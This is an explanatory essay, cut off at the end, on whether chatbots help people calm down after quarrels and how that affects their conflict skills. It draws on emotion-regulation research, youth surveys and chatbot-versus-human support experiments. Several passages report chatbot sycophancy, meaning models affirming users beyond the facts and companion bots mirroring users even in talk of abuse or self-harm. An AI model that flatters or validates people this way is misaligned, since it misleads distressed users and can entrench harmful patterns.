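# Chatbots as partners in managing emotion, and their effect on conflict skills

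## How do people manage emotions through others, and where do chatbots come in?

Emotion regulation is what people do to change which emotions they have, how strongly they feel them and how much they show them. People often do this with others, for example by phoning a sister or complaining to a colleague when upset. Psychologists call this interpersonal emotion regulation, which includes both changing one's own feelings with another person's help and changing another person's feelings. The person someone turns to for help is their regulation partner. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people have increasingly used chatbots, programs that answer typed or spoken messages in ordinary language, as regulation partners.

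Quarrels are a hard case because people have to deal with both their own feelings and the other person, and help with the feelings may do nothing for the relationship. Someone could calm down with help after every argument and never get better at handling arguments. Asking whether chatbots help people after a quarrel therefore means asking about both mood and skill, and the answers could differ. Most of the concepts for thinking about either come from research that predates chatbots.

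### A quarrel between flatmates

Hannah has an exam at nine in the morning. The night before, her flatmate Joe has friends over, and they talk and play music next to her bedroom until two. At midnight she asks them to keep it down, and they do for half an hour. She thinks the exam went badly. When Joe comes home that afternoon, she tells him he is the most selfish person she has ever lived with. Joe, who had forgotten the date, says that she could have reminded him and that he lives there too, then goes out again. By evening they are not speaking, and Hannah is on her bed with her phone, deciding who to tell.

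The standard account of what Hannah can do about her anger is the process model, which the Stanford psychologist James Gross set out in 1998. In this model, an emotion builds up in a sequence. Hannah is in a situation, attends to some part of it, appraises that part (judges what it means for things she cares about), and responds with a feeling, a racing heart and a raised voice. She can intervene at each step. In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, Liu and Ishfaq (2026) list the usual interventions: situation selection, situation modification, attentional deployment, cognitive change and response modulation.

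Situation selection happens before the trouble starts. If Hannah sees Joe's message about having people over, she can sleep at her sister's. Once she is at home with the noise, she can modify the situation by asking Joe to move everyone to the kitchen. If that fails, she can deploy her attention elsewhere, such as onto her notes or a podcast. Counting the hours of sleep she is losing also directs her attention, but unhelpfully. Cognitive change means altering the appraisal. Its best-known form is reappraisal, which is changing a feeling by changing how one interprets the situation. Hannah might tell herself that Joe mixed up the dates, or that one exam out of eight doesn't decide a degree. Response modulation comes last, when she is already angry. She can breathe slowly, or she can keep her face still and say nothing, which psychologists call suppression. Her response can then change the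 situation. If she calls Joe selfish and offends him, the sequence starts again for both of them.

The point at which a person steps into the sequence matters, at least in the laboratory. In an experiment from the same year, Gross showed 120 people a disgusting medical film. He told some to think about it in a detached way and others to hide their reactions, while the rest just watched. Both instructions made people look less disgusted, but only the detached viewers felt less disgusted. Those who hid their reactions showed more bodily arousal than people who just watched.

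Reappraisal may not be enough for Hannah if Joe does this every week. In a 2013 study, Allison Troy and colleagues found that people who were good at reappraisal had fewer depressive symptoms if the stress in their lives was outside their control, but more if they could have changed it. This correlation could have other explanations, but it's plausible that reappraisal makes people less likely to act on a problem. If Hannah talks herself out of her anger, she may also lose the motivation to ask Joe for a rule about exam weeks, so feeling calmer wouldn't by itself show that she had handled the conflict better.

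### Regulating through someone else

Liu and Ishfaq write that the foundational models focus mostly on what happens inside the individual, whereas in practice people often cope with the help of others. Hannah's sister Ruth could act at any of Gross's five points. She could offer a bed, text Joe, change the subject, suggest that Joe forgot, or tell Hannah to take a breath before answering him.

In their 2013 article *Interpersonal Emotion Regulation*, Jamil Zaki and Craig Williams sorted this kind of help into four categories, using two distinctions. Regulation is intrinsic when people seek out company to change their own feelings, and extrinsic when they try to change someone else's. A process is response-dependent if it works only when the other person reacts in the right way, and response-independent if it works whatever the other person does. Researchers still start from this article.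 *Team sport as a potential context for interpersonal emotion regulation* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026), for example, credits the concept of interpersonal emotion regulation to Zaki and Williams.

| | Response-dependent | Response-independent |
|---|---|---|
| **Intrinsic** | Hannah tells Ruth about the row and feels better because Ruth points out that she can resit the exam. If Ruth had yawned, Hannah would feel worse. | Hannah tells Ruth about the row and, in finding the words, notices that she is more frightened of failing than angry with Joe. Ruth has barely spoken. |
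| **Extrinsic** | Joe apologises to calm Hannah down. He counts it a success, and stops feeling guilty, only when he sees her soften. | Joe leaves a coffee and a note outside Hannah's door. Having tried to cheer her up makes him feel better, whether or not she opens it. |

The bottom-right cell looks odd because extrinsic regulation is meant to benefit the other person. Zaki and Williams think helping can reward the helper without any sign that the help has worked.

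A single conversation can fall into both of the intrinsic cells. Hannah may feel better partly because she put the story into words and partly because of what Ruth said, and she probably couldn't say how much each helped. With a chatbot, too, the reply may be what helps her, or typing out the story may help about as much as a diary would, in which case the quality of the reply hardly matters. An experiment that compares talking to a chatbot with doing nothing can't separate these possibilities. Researchers also need a group that writes the story down and gets no reply.

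Zaki and Williams confined their term to live social interaction. An exchange with a chatbot is live, and whether to call it social is mostly a matter of definition. The definition makes little difference to Hannah's own feelings. It matters more for the extrinsic half of the table, because in a normal friendship Hannah would also comfort Ruth, but she doesn't comfort a chatbot. Liu and Ishfaq found this worry among young adults. They asked 17 Americans aged 18 to 25, all with mild to moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression, to design a chatbot for emotionally difficult situations. One of the three problems identified in the sessions was that chatbots might discourage reciprocity.

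A chatbot can still take part in extrinsic regulation indirectly, as when Hannah asks it how to word a message so that Joe won't get angry. One of Liu and Ishfaq's participants described doing something similar. He told an AI how a difficult person usually reacts to important conversations, and asked for wording that wouldn't provoke them and a way to end the conversation if he had to.

One of the four situations in that study is much like Hannah's. The user has had a frustrating conflict with a parent, roommate or partner and feels dismissed or overwhelmed. The researchers specified that the user wants help steadying themselves and deciding how to respond, and does not want the chatbot to take their side. That is reasonable to design for, but it isn't obvious that people who are furious with a flatmate ask a chatbot for that.

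### What telling the story does

Hannah is about to do what Bernard Rimé, a psychologist at Louvain in Belgium, calls the social sharing of emotion, which means telling other people what happened and how it felt. Rimé has spent much of his career studying it. In studies he and his colleagues began publishing in 1991, people said they had shared the large majority of the emotional episodes the researchers asked them to recall, usually the same day and often with several people.

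Talking about an upsetting experience may not help people recover from it, though most people believe it does. In experiments Rimé published with Emmanuelle Zech in 2005, some participants talked about their feelings about an upsetting experience and others had a conversation that left the emotion out. Those who talked about their feelings rated the conversation as more beneficial, but they had not recovered any better.

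In *Beyond the Myth of Venting* (2012), Frédéric Nils and Rimé then tested whether the listener's reply makes the difference. They showed participants an upsetting film and had each of them talk about it with a partner. They had told some partners to give comfort and understanding, and others to help the participant see the film differently. Comforting replies made participants feel less alone but did little for their later distress, whereas reframing replies reduced it.

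Ruth might comfort Hannah by saying that she must be exhausted and that anyone would be livid. She might help Hannah reframe the situation by asking whether Joe knew the exam was that morning. She can do both, and a tactful sister would probably start with comfort. The comforting reply includes validation, which means telling someone that their feelings make sense. It doesn't have to mean that their actions were right. Ruth can say that fury is natural on four hours' sleep and leave open whether Joe deserved what Hannah called him.

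Nils and Rimé's film experiment applies only partly to quarrels. Nobody had wronged the participants, and they had nobody to make up with afterwards, so the result is evidence about distress but not about conflict. It also doesn't show what happens when the reframing is wrong, for instance when a listener who has heard only one side persuades Hannah that a thoughtless flatmate meant well.

Zech and Rimé's experiments give good reason to be wary of one popular measure, asking people whether a conversation helped. In a survey of Americans aged 12 to 21, described in Psychiatric News' *More than one in eight U.S. youth use AI chatbots*, 92% of those who had asked generative AI for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous found the advice somewhat or very helpful. People in Zech and Rimé's experiments would have said much the same about conversations that changed nothing. HealthDay's *Nearly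 1 in 5 young people turn to AI chatbots* (2026), which covers the follow-up to that survey, also reports the researchers' warning that such approval may reflect a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users more than the quality of its guidance.

### When talking goes round in circles

Suppose Hannah rings Ruth on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday, and each time they go over what Joe said, what he must have meant, what he is probably telling his friends, and how awful it all is. Amanda Rose named this pattern co-rumination in 2002. She defined it as repeatedly discussing a problem with someone and dwelling on the bad feelings without moving towards a solution. It includes speculating about the problem's causes and consequences, and encouraging each other to keep going.

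Rose gave questionnaires to about 600 schoolchildren from third to ninth grade (roughly ages 8 to 15). Those who co-ruminated more had closer friendships but also more symptoms of anxiety and depression. This makes the habit hard to notice for those doing it, because the conversations that may be keeping Hannah upset also make Ruth feel like a good sister. Rose collected the data at a single point in time, so the study could not establish whether the talking caused the symptoms or unhappy children simply had more to talk about. The idea also doesn't fit chatbots exactly. A chatbot can easily encourage someone to keep talking, but it has no troubles of its own to discuss, so "co-rumination" may be the wrong term for what results.

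Excessive reassurance seeking is a different habit from co-rumination, though the two often occur together. In the 1990s, Thomas Joiner and colleagues defined it as a stable tendency to repeatedly ask others for assurance that one is lovable and worthy, even after they have given it. If Hannah were seeking reassurance rather than co-ruminating about Joe, she would want to hear that she is not a horrible person, and would ask again an hour after hearing it.

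The theory behind the concept goes back to James Coyne's 1976 work on depression, which describes a loop. A depressed person asks for reassurance, and friends give it with growing irritation. The person notices the irritation, doubts that the reassurance was sincere, and asks for more, until the friends begin to withdraw. In Coyne's theory, the friends' irritation does harm because it increases the doubt. It may also do some good, since it is one of the few things that stop the asking.

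Something that looks like reassurance seeking already happens with chatbots. In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old from Texas, said he was so scared of failing an early chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK and whether his grade average would still be fine. One evening is not a stable tendency, and he was worried about grades rather than whether anyone loved him, but his account shows how a person can keep asking when the partner is always available.

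### Seeking help and finding that it helps

People who readily turn to others when they are upset aren't necessarily the ones who find it most helpful. In 2018, Craig Williams, Sylvia Morelli, Desmond Ong and Jamil Zaki published the Interpersonal Regulation Questionnaire, which measures the two separately. People agree or disagree with 16 statements, some measuring tendency (how readily they go to others) and the rest efficacy (how much they think it helps). Negative and positive feelings have separate scores, since people also seek company to enjoy good news.

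Hannah could have a high tendency and a low efficacy if she always rings someone but usually feels no better. If she switches to a chatbot, she might seek out people less without changing her opinion of their help. She might also come to think less of their help by comparison. A researcher who uses one combined score for "seeking support" could not tell these outcomes apart.

Another questionnaire, by Stefan Hofmann, Joseph Carpenter and Joshua Curtiss (2016), has scales for four things people want from others: to share and boost good feelings, to get perspective on a problem, to be soothed, and to see how others cope. Separate scales are useful for studying chatbots because a chatbot may well be better at meeting one of these needs than another.

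All of these scores are self-reported, even in intervention studies. Li and colleagues assigned three classes of Chinese sixth-graders to eight weeks of volleyball, badminton or ordinary PE lessons, with 114 pupils in the final analysis. Scores for interpersonal regulation developed more favourably in the volleyball class. The researchers acknowledge that, with only one class per condition, something else about that class could explain the difference. The study also relied on pupils' descriptions of themselves and did not record how they treated their teammates.

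### What counts as a conflict skill

Conflict skills are the abilities a person uses to handle a dispute: staying calm, seeing the other side, stating one's needs, negotiating, and repairing the relationship afterwards, such as by apologising or changing one's behaviour. For Hannah, this would mean waiting until she can talk without shouting, working out that Joe had probably forgotten, and telling him that she needs quiet before exams rather than criticising his character. She and Joe might then agree to put exam dates on the fridge, and she might apologise for calling him selfish.

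Other researchers list similar skills. ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* describes the work of Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, who says adolescents learn emotional regulation, conflict resolution, perspective-taking and boundary-setting mostly through emotionally charged interactions with other people. Emotion regulation is one of several skills on these lists. A tool that improved only that skill would make people calmer without helping them handle conflicts, such as asking a flatmate to be quiet.

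Making up is not always the skilled way to handle a conflict. If Joe were a bully, Hannah might show good judgment by moving out, but a researcher who counted only apologies and reconciliations would score that choice as a failure. This is a problem for experiments on advice, because the experimenter usually knows only one side of the conflict.

Researchers measure these skills in very different ways, and the choice of method matters a good deal. The easiest method is self-report. The Interpersonal Competence Questionnaire, which Duane Buhrmester, Wyndol Furman and colleagues published in 1988, has people rate how well they handle various situations, including disagreements with a close companion. But people are poor judges of some of these abilities. In 2019, Brett Murphy and Scott Lilienfeld pooled studies that compared people's ratings of how well they understand others' thoughts and feelings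 with their scores on tests of that ability. The correlation was about 0.1, so self-ratings accounted for around 1% of the variation in scores. Self-report is therefore close to useless as a measure of this ability, though it may still reflect motivation or confidence.

Many experiments rely on stated intentions instead. Participants read about a conflict or describe one of their own, have a conversation about it, and then rate how likely they are to apologise or contact the other person. Intentions are convenient because a single conversation can shift them within minutes, but they tend to change more than behaviour does. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) combined 47 experiments in which a treatment had changed people's intentions. On average, intentions shifted by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. Much of that research concerned behaviours such as exercise and condom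 use. An apology also requires facing someone who may still be angry, so the gap could easily be wider there, but that is a guess.

Observing behaviour is the most direct way to measure conflict skills. From the 1980s, John Gottman and Robert Levenson filmed married couples in a laboratory discussing a real disagreement for about fifteen minutes, while instruments recorded their heart rates. Trained coders then scored the recordings for behaviours such as contempt, defensiveness and humour. The method is slow and expensive, and people may behave better when they know they are being filmed. A cheaper option is to have the participant role-play a dispute with an actor or a simulated partner, or to ask the other person in a real conflict how the conversation went. Asking the other person is so easy and informative that studies should explain why they leave it out.

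When chatbots are involved, it also matters whether people could use them during the test. If Hannah sends Joe a gracious message that a chatbot wrote, Joe may well forgive her, but an observer can learn almost nothing from the message about what Hannah can do. Unaided performance is how well a person does a task without the tool. Transfer is the use of something learned in one setting in a different one, such as a real dispute after simulated practice. A claim that chatbots build or weaken conflict skills needs evidence about both, ideally from behaviour.

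### How common the habit is

Estimates of how many young people talk to chatbots about their feelings range from 5% to nearly 60%. Most of that variation probably comes from how the questions were worded.

The newest American figures come from two surveys released on the same day in October 2026. The Jed Foundation (2026), a suicide-prevention charity, surveyed more than 5,500 middle and high school students between October 2025 and April 2026. The students attended schools in the charity's own programmes, so they are not a national sample. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,211 children aged 9 to 17. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) gives the main results of that survey, including that 65% of the children, and 77% of the teenagers, had used AI in their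 free time. Those results cover use and enjoyment but not emotional support. Common Sense Media's earlier report, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), is more useful on emotional support and draws on a survey of 1,204 children in March 2026.

Three other organisations have asked related questions. Silberling (2026), in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*, reports the Pew Research Center's figures from February 2026. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and published the results in *JAMA Pediatrics*; The Washington Times (2026) reports the main number. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, asked about the 2024–25 school year, and its sample included 1,000 students, according to Knutsson (2025) in *Teens turning to AI for love and comfort*.

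| Kind of help | Source | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional or mental-health support | The Jed Foundation | Used AI when sad, stressed or lonely | Nearly 3 in 5 students |
| | CDT | The student or a friend talked with AI to get mental-health support | 42% of students |
| | Common Sense Media | Ever used AI to discuss feelings or personal problems | 37% of AI users aged 9–17 |
| | The Washington Times, on RAND | Sought help from a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% of people aged 12–21 |
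| | Silberling, on Pew | Uses chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% of teenagers |
| | Common Sense Media | Would go to a chatbot first about feelings | 5% of all aged 9–17 |
| Friendship and relationships | The Jed Foundation | Uses AI for relationship or problem-solving advice | Nearly a third of students |
| | Common Sense Media | Ever used AI to practise conversations or social skills | 40% of AI users aged 9–17 |

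The highest figure is the loosest. Using AI when stressed is not the same as using it about stress. McKenzie Craig, a 17-year-old in Massachusetts, told NPR that she turns to a chatbot when she is overwhelmed with tasks and has it help her put them in order, and on a literal reading she would count. The number also moves between accounts. The Jed Foundation's *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026) puts it at more than half, while NPR has nearly two-thirds for a category that takes in companionship as well. CDT's 42% is too high for a different reason, since one heavy user with many friends can produce several yeses. (ASU News cites the same group's figures for friendship and romance and leaves out the friends, which makes them sound like the students' own habits.)

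In Common Sense Media's March survey, 5% of AI users discussed their feelings with AI daily and another 8% weekly, so most of the 37% who do so do it only occasionally. Asked whom they would go to first about feelings or personal problems, 56% of all the children chose a trusted adult and 32% a friend. Pew found a similar pattern. Nearly a third of American teenagers use chatbots every day, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*, but only 12% use them for emotional support. Most teenagers who use chatbots use them mainly for homework.

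The habit is growing, though. RAND's figure rose by almost half in a year, from 13.1% to 19.2%. Some of the increase might come from wording, because the earlier survey asked about feeling sad, angry or nervous, and press accounts of the later one add "stressed", a very common feeling among students. That change seems unlikely to explain the whole increase. Most of these young people had told nobody about the habit, according to The Washington Times.

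Unhappy and lonely people are more likely to turn to chatbots with their feelings. Common Sense Media found that 16% of children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10 would take their feelings to a chatbot first, compared with 2% of the happiest. In Britain, University of Bath researchers found that one in four students turned to chatbots for mental-health help, and that those with the lowest well-being were the most likely to rely on them, according to Times Higher Education's *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (2026). A simple comparison of users with non-users will therefore make chatbots look bad even if they do no harm, and these findings don't show that chatbots make anyone unhappy.

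The figures for advice about friendships and relationships are rougher. The Jed Foundation's "nearly a third" combines relationship advice with problem-solving. In CDT's survey, 43% of students said they had asked AI for advice on their real-life relationships, according to Futurism, though that figure may include friends' use, like the others from the same survey. *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, from Common Sense Media, reports an earlier poll about chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner. About a third of the teenagers who used these companions had chosen to discuss something important or serious with one instead of a real person.

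None of these surveys measures how many people ask chatbots for advice about conflict, as Hannah is about to do. RAND's question mentions anger, so the answers must include some quarrels, but also a lot of exam anxiety. Company records could help, and Anthropic has published the share of conversations with its Claude models that seek personal guidance, but that category is also broader than conflict. The existing evidence is testimony from teenagers, who told Ha's group at Arizona State that people their age go to a chatbot for validation after an argument with a boyfriend or girlfriend. If nearly a third of American students ask AI for relationship or problem-solving advice, the share who ask about a particular fight is presumably smaller, but nobody has measured it yet.

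## How does a chatbot differ from a friend at calming someone down?

At half past ten that evening, Hannah can ring Ruth or open a chatbot. Either would probably leave her somewhat calmer within minutes. It is harder to say which would calm her more, because most experiments compare chatbots with strangers, imagined colleagues or a blank page rather than with a friend like Ruth. Still, the differences between a chatbot and a friend suggest where each should do better.

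### Availability

A chatbot replies in seconds at any hour, while Ruth may be asleep. This availability should help most with response modulation, the last step in Gross's process model. Hannah has a furious message to Joe half typed and needs something to slow her down now. People also use chatbots when their friends are awake but asking them feels awkward. In *GPT-Powered Chatbot-Based Positive Psychology Intervention for Well-Being Among Parents of Children*, a study of parents of autistic children, one mother said she turned to the chatbot when she was overwhelmed and it wasn't convenient to talk to other people.

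A chatbot's constant availability could do harm by keeping a person's attention on the quarrel. If no friend picks up the phone, Hannah has to watch television or go to bed, and anger usually fades with time. With a chatbot, she can retell the quarrel until three in the morning without worrying about wearing it out. Users expect chatbots to respond to their stories without tiring, according to *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots*. A chatbot also shows no irritation, so in Coyne's reassurance-seeking loop it should cause less doubt than a friend would, but also do less to stop the repeated requests for reassurance.

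### Fear of judgment

Hannah may not want her sister Ruth to know what she called Joe. If she leaves it out, Ruth will be helping with an incomplete account of the quarrel. A partner whose opinion doesn't worry Hannah could help with appraisal because she can tell that partner the whole story.

Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, tested whether people fear judgment less from AI. In one experiment, 600 employed Americans imagined arriving late for work and listened to a recording of a rude supervisor. After writing about the encounter, they all heard the same supportive message, which the researchers attributed to either a coworker or an AI system. Fear of negative evaluation averaged 3.00 out of 5 with the AI and 3.45 with the coworker, and anxiety was also lower with the AI (3.19 against 3.73). A second experiment with 1,099 people had similar results,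 and a stranger on a support hotline worried people about as much as a coworker did.

The advantage for mood disappeared when the exchanges were real. In a third experiment, 448 people described a bad encounter of their own and received a single reply, from either GPT-3.5 Turbo or another person. Those who wrote to the AI again feared judgment less (1.39 against 1.74), but the two groups did not differ detectably in negative feelings, anxiety or stress. Raveendhran and Foulk had predicted this because real replies vary in quality, and they argue that AI support helped indirectly by lowering fear of judgment. That inference is shaky, and the direct comparison is a safer guide, because people reported their fear and their mood at the same time, and a bad mood may itself make someone worry about what others think.

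The researchers also counted emotional words and found no more anger, anxiety or sadness in messages to the AI. A word count can't detect an insult that someone left out, so people may still confess more to a chatbot. Some fear of judgment is useful, though. If Ruth goes quiet when she hears the word "selfish", Hannah may realise that she owes Joe an apology.

### What each partner knows and remembers

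Ruth and the chatbot both hear only Hannah's side, but Ruth can partly correct for this because she has met Joe and knows how Hannah gets before exams. This should help with cognitive change, because Ruth can tell a likely reappraisal from a merely comforting one. A chatbot can produce five charitable explanations of Joe's behaviour in seconds, but it has no evidence about him beyond what Hannah types. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to affirm the user more than the facts warrant, also makes it less likely to question her account. Ruth can also change the situation by texting Joe, which most chatbots can't do.

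Ruth's view of Joe may not stay fair for long if she mostly hears complaints about him. In experiments that PsyPost describes, people read short scenes in which someone vented about another person, then rated how much they liked each of them. Venting could bring listeners closer to the speaker and distance them from the person being complained about, according to *When Venting To Friends Works (And When It Doesn’t)*. Unlike a chatbot, Ruth will be at Hannah's birthday party, where she might still be cold to Joe long after the flatmates have made up.

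Ruth's memory also has advantages. She will notice if this is the third row about noise since September, and she may suggest a rule for exam weeks, or a different flat. Such suggestions help Hannah modify her situation or select a new one, and they require seeing the quarrels as a series. Whether a chatbot remembers details from earlier conversations depends on the product and its settings. If it starts afresh, it may offer Hannah a soothing reappraisal every time and never raise the pattern. A chatbot that keeps a record could raise it, but would have only Hannah's versions of the quarrels.

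### A partner with no needs of its own

A friend who is having a bad day may not be much help. Ginosar Yaari, Boker Segal and Tamir (2026), in *Put Your Oxygen Mask on First*, tested whether people who feel worse are less able to make others feel better. They first showed 64 pairs of strangers eight unpleasant images and asked one person in each pair to cheer up the other. The more an image upset the helper, the less the helper improved how the other person felt about it. The correlation was weak and doesn't establish that the helper's distress made the help less effective.

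The second study was an experiment with 110 couples in which one partner watched distressing film clips. The helper watched half the clips too, and only heard the partner describe the other half. Helpers felt less bad when they had only heard a description (3.87 against 4.43 on a seven-point scale). They were also better at helping, as their partners ended up feeling less bad (2.96, compared with 3.22 when both had watched). Observers who coded the recordings found that the less upset helpers used slightly more strategies. These helpers also reflected their partner's feelings back more often (in 41% of attempts, compared with 32%), for example by saying that the clip seemed to have made the partner sad. Reflecting feelings back was associated with better results.

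So someone who wants to calm down should probably avoid a helper who is upset about the same thing. A third flatmate whom Joe's friends also kept awake would be a poor choice for Hannah. A chatbot wasn't kept awake, and it can produce reflective sentences on any topic. But Ruth wasn't there either and, like the more successful helpers in the experiment, knows what happened only from a description, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a chatbot to her.

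The study also doesn't establish that a partner who reports no distress is best, because even the calmer helpers felt fairly bad and nobody tested one who felt nothing. People also had to describe the clip to helpers who hadn't seen it, so distress wasn't the only difference between the two conditions. The outcomes differed by about a quarter of a point, and the researchers had not preregistered their hypotheses for the couples. Ginosar Yaari and colleagues also suggest that a helper's distress could have social benefits, because it may lead to more empathy and affection. Ruth's indignation, for example, might do little to reduce Hannah's anger but still make her feel loved.

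Next week Ruth may be the one in tears, and working out how to comfort her could be good practice for Hannah. In a 2017 study, Bruce Doré and colleagues followed members of an online network who helped one another see their problems differently, a technique called reappraisal. Over three weeks, those who helped others more often came to use reappraisal more in their own lives, and their depressive symptoms fell further. More motivated members may have done more of everything, so this only suggests that helping others caused the improvements. Still, someone who took every upset to a chatbot would lose whatever practice comes from comforting a friend in return.

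### How much calmer people feel

*AI as your ally* (Hu, Chua and colleagues, 2025) compared venting to a chatbot with writing that gets no reply. In the study, 150 university students in Singapore vented about an irritating experience twice, a week apart, once to a chatbot and once in a Word document, in random order. The chatbot was Snapchat's My AI, and students chatted with it for ten minutes, according to Singapore Management University.

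Students were less angry, frustrated and afraid after using the chatbot than after using the document. Dolan (2024) reports in *AI-assisted venting can boost psychological well-being, study suggests* that they were no less sad, and that there was no detectable difference in stress, loneliness or how supported they felt. The chatbot's reply therefore seems to help with heated emotions like Hannah's without feeling like company.

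The chatbot may have done better than the document partly because ten minutes alone with an irritation might keep someone angry, and students filled in the surveys after each session. In a 2002 experiment, Brad Bushman provoked students and had some of them hit a punchbag while thinking about the person who had annoyed them. They ended up angrier than students who had sat quietly. A third session in which the Singapore students did something unrelated would have helped to show whether the document had kept them angry. Meilan Hu, who led the study, told Dolan that it was too short to explore long-term benefits.

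Good questions may account for much of a chatbot's effect, and the content of its replies may matter less than expected. *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots* compared a chatbot that only asked questions, prompting people to write about stressful events, with versions that added advice or emotional support. People rated the questions-only version about as effective as the others, or possibly more effective. The added support may have been poor, though, since the advice was general.

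Believing that the listener is human doesn't seem to add much relief either. In a follow-up experiment in *Emotional support through AI*, Hu, Ho and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 279 people to vent to a chatbot or to what they thought was a person. AI wrote the replies in both cases, with light editing to make the "human" ones convincing. Stress and loneliness fell, and perceived support rose, by similar amounts in both groups. Loneliness improved here but not in the earlier experiment, probably because the comparison was different. This time the researchers compared people before and after venting. They had no group that wrote without getting a reply, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from the replies.

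Self-reports from committed users are also positive, but are weaker evidence. *Emotional Coregulation in Close Relationships with AI Agents* (2026) surveyed 48 people who considered themselves in a friendship or romance with ChatGPT or with Replika, an app that offers an embodied companion. In co-regulation, two partners' emotions influence each other, either by converging (contagion) or by one balancing the other (counter-regulation). Users reported both, and said that conversations improved their mood. Counter-regulation was a key factor in the improvement, but how human the agent seemed did not predict it. People who feel little when using these products don't form relationships with them, so the survey can't show how a typical user would feel.

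When people only imagine being offered help, they prefer humans. In *Interpersonal Emotion Regulation and AI*, an undergraduate thesis, Fox (2026) asked 211 people to imagine a romantic partner, a friend or a chatbot offering to help with their feelings. They rated the offer on qualities such as helpfulness, validation and manipulation, and offers from the partner and the friend both rated better than the chatbot's. This is one of the few studies to include an actual friend. But nobody received any help, so it measures expectations, and expectations about chatbots are often wrong.

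### What changes when people know it is a chatbot

People often rate AI replies as more empathic than human ones when they don't know who wrote them, but rate the same replies lower once they learn that AI wrote them. Psychologists call this drop the label effect. *AI can help people feel heard* (2024) found that AI-generated messages made recipients feel more heard than messages from people did, but that recipients felt less heard when they believed a message came from AI.

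*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for the label effect, from nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a human had. Replies labeled as human seemed more empathic and supportive, and produced more positive and fewer negative emotions. Ratings dropped if participants suspected that the supposed human had used AI.

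The effect is small or absent in some settings. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked 641 people to judge advice for a friend facing a break-up. People had written half of the texts and GPT-4 the rest, and the researchers varied the label separately from the true author. These are the average ratings of overall quality, out of 5:

| True author | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI |
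|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.64 | 3.52 |
| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 3.91 |

The actual author made more difference than the label, whose effect was too small to be statistically reliable. In a second experiment with 500 participants and more conspicuous labels, the AI label lowered ratings of quality and emotional empathy, but participants still preferred what GPT-4 had written. But these participants were judging advice to somebody else, and someone in distress may care more about whether a person wrote the words.

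Hannah will know that she is talking to a chatbot, so the relevant comparison for her is between AI and human replies that are both openly labelled. People in the 2024 experiment felt equally heard by both, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose between the two. Across four studies, participants picked a human reply 57% to 62% of the time but rated the AI replies they received higher. In the last study, 148 people described events from their own lives and rated the AI replies about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale.

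The human replies in these studies came mostly from research assistants and online participants. When Wenger and colleagues used human replies that earlier researchers had selected for quality, the AI's lead shrank from about 0.8 points to 0.2. They acknowledge that someone who knows the recipient might do better still. A preference for human empathy could be sensible if people have their friends in mind.

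Labelling a reply as a chatbot's or a person's seems to change people's opinion of it more than how calm it leaves them. In *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, people who learned only afterwards that their counsellor had been a chatbot lowered their rating of its support from 7.12 to 6.61. Yet among those who knew from the start, average stress about their problem fell from 6.45 to 5.91. Relief was also similar under both labels in the follow-up venting experiment, although its 279 participants were too few to rule out a small emotional difference of the kind Rubin and colleagues could detect.

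Raveendhran and Foulk found a contrary result when they had people chat with GPT-4o and told half of them that they were talking to a trained hotline worker. In one experiment, those who knew it was AI rated the support as more effective (3.00 against 2.59). The researchers explain this by saying that people expect little empathy from AI and are pleasantly surprised. Another possibility is that people doubted the hotline worker was real because the messages read like GPT-4o's. If low expectations are the reason, the advantage should fade as people get used to chatbots.

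### Validation that goes nowhere

A calming reply can still keep a quarrel going. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 30,000 screenshots of conversations with companion chatbots that users had posted on Reddit. The chatbots closely mirrored users' emotions and consistently affirmed them, including in some conversations that turned to abuse or self-harm. Users tend to post striking exchanges, and the typical screenshot showed only five turns, so the screenshots are poor evidence about ordinary conversations. They also date from 2022 and 2023, and chatbots have changed a lot since.

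In the couples experiment, reflecting a partner's feelings was associated with better results, and a person who feels understood may be more willing to hear another view. Mirroring becomes a problem when each reply reflects the latest complaint and the conversation gets no closer to a decision, a pattern that resembles co-rumination. Nils and Rimé found that comfort alone did little to reduce later distress, which suggests that Hannah could feel better after such a conversation but be just as angry at breakfast.

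There is little evidence on whether people keep returning to a chatbot with the same grievance or worry. Some individual accounts describe it, including one of a Texas teenager who kept asking ChatGPT whether he would pass chemistry. But an experiment on a single ten-minute conversation can't detect such a habit. Researchers would need to follow people through several conversations about one quarrel and record their distress and whether they had decided what to do.

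### Relief without learning

If the chatbot suggests that Joe forgot the exam and Hannah calms down, the reappraisal has worked, but she didn't produce it. She may remember the idea next time, or she may open the chatbot again. Letting the chatbot do the reappraising is a form of offloading, which means handing a task to a tool instead of doing it oneself. This is tempting because chatbots are good at reappraising. *A Robot-Led Intervention for Emotion Regulation* (Laban, Wang and Gunes, 2025) cites earlier research in which GPT-4 outperformed people at writing effective and empathic reappraisals.

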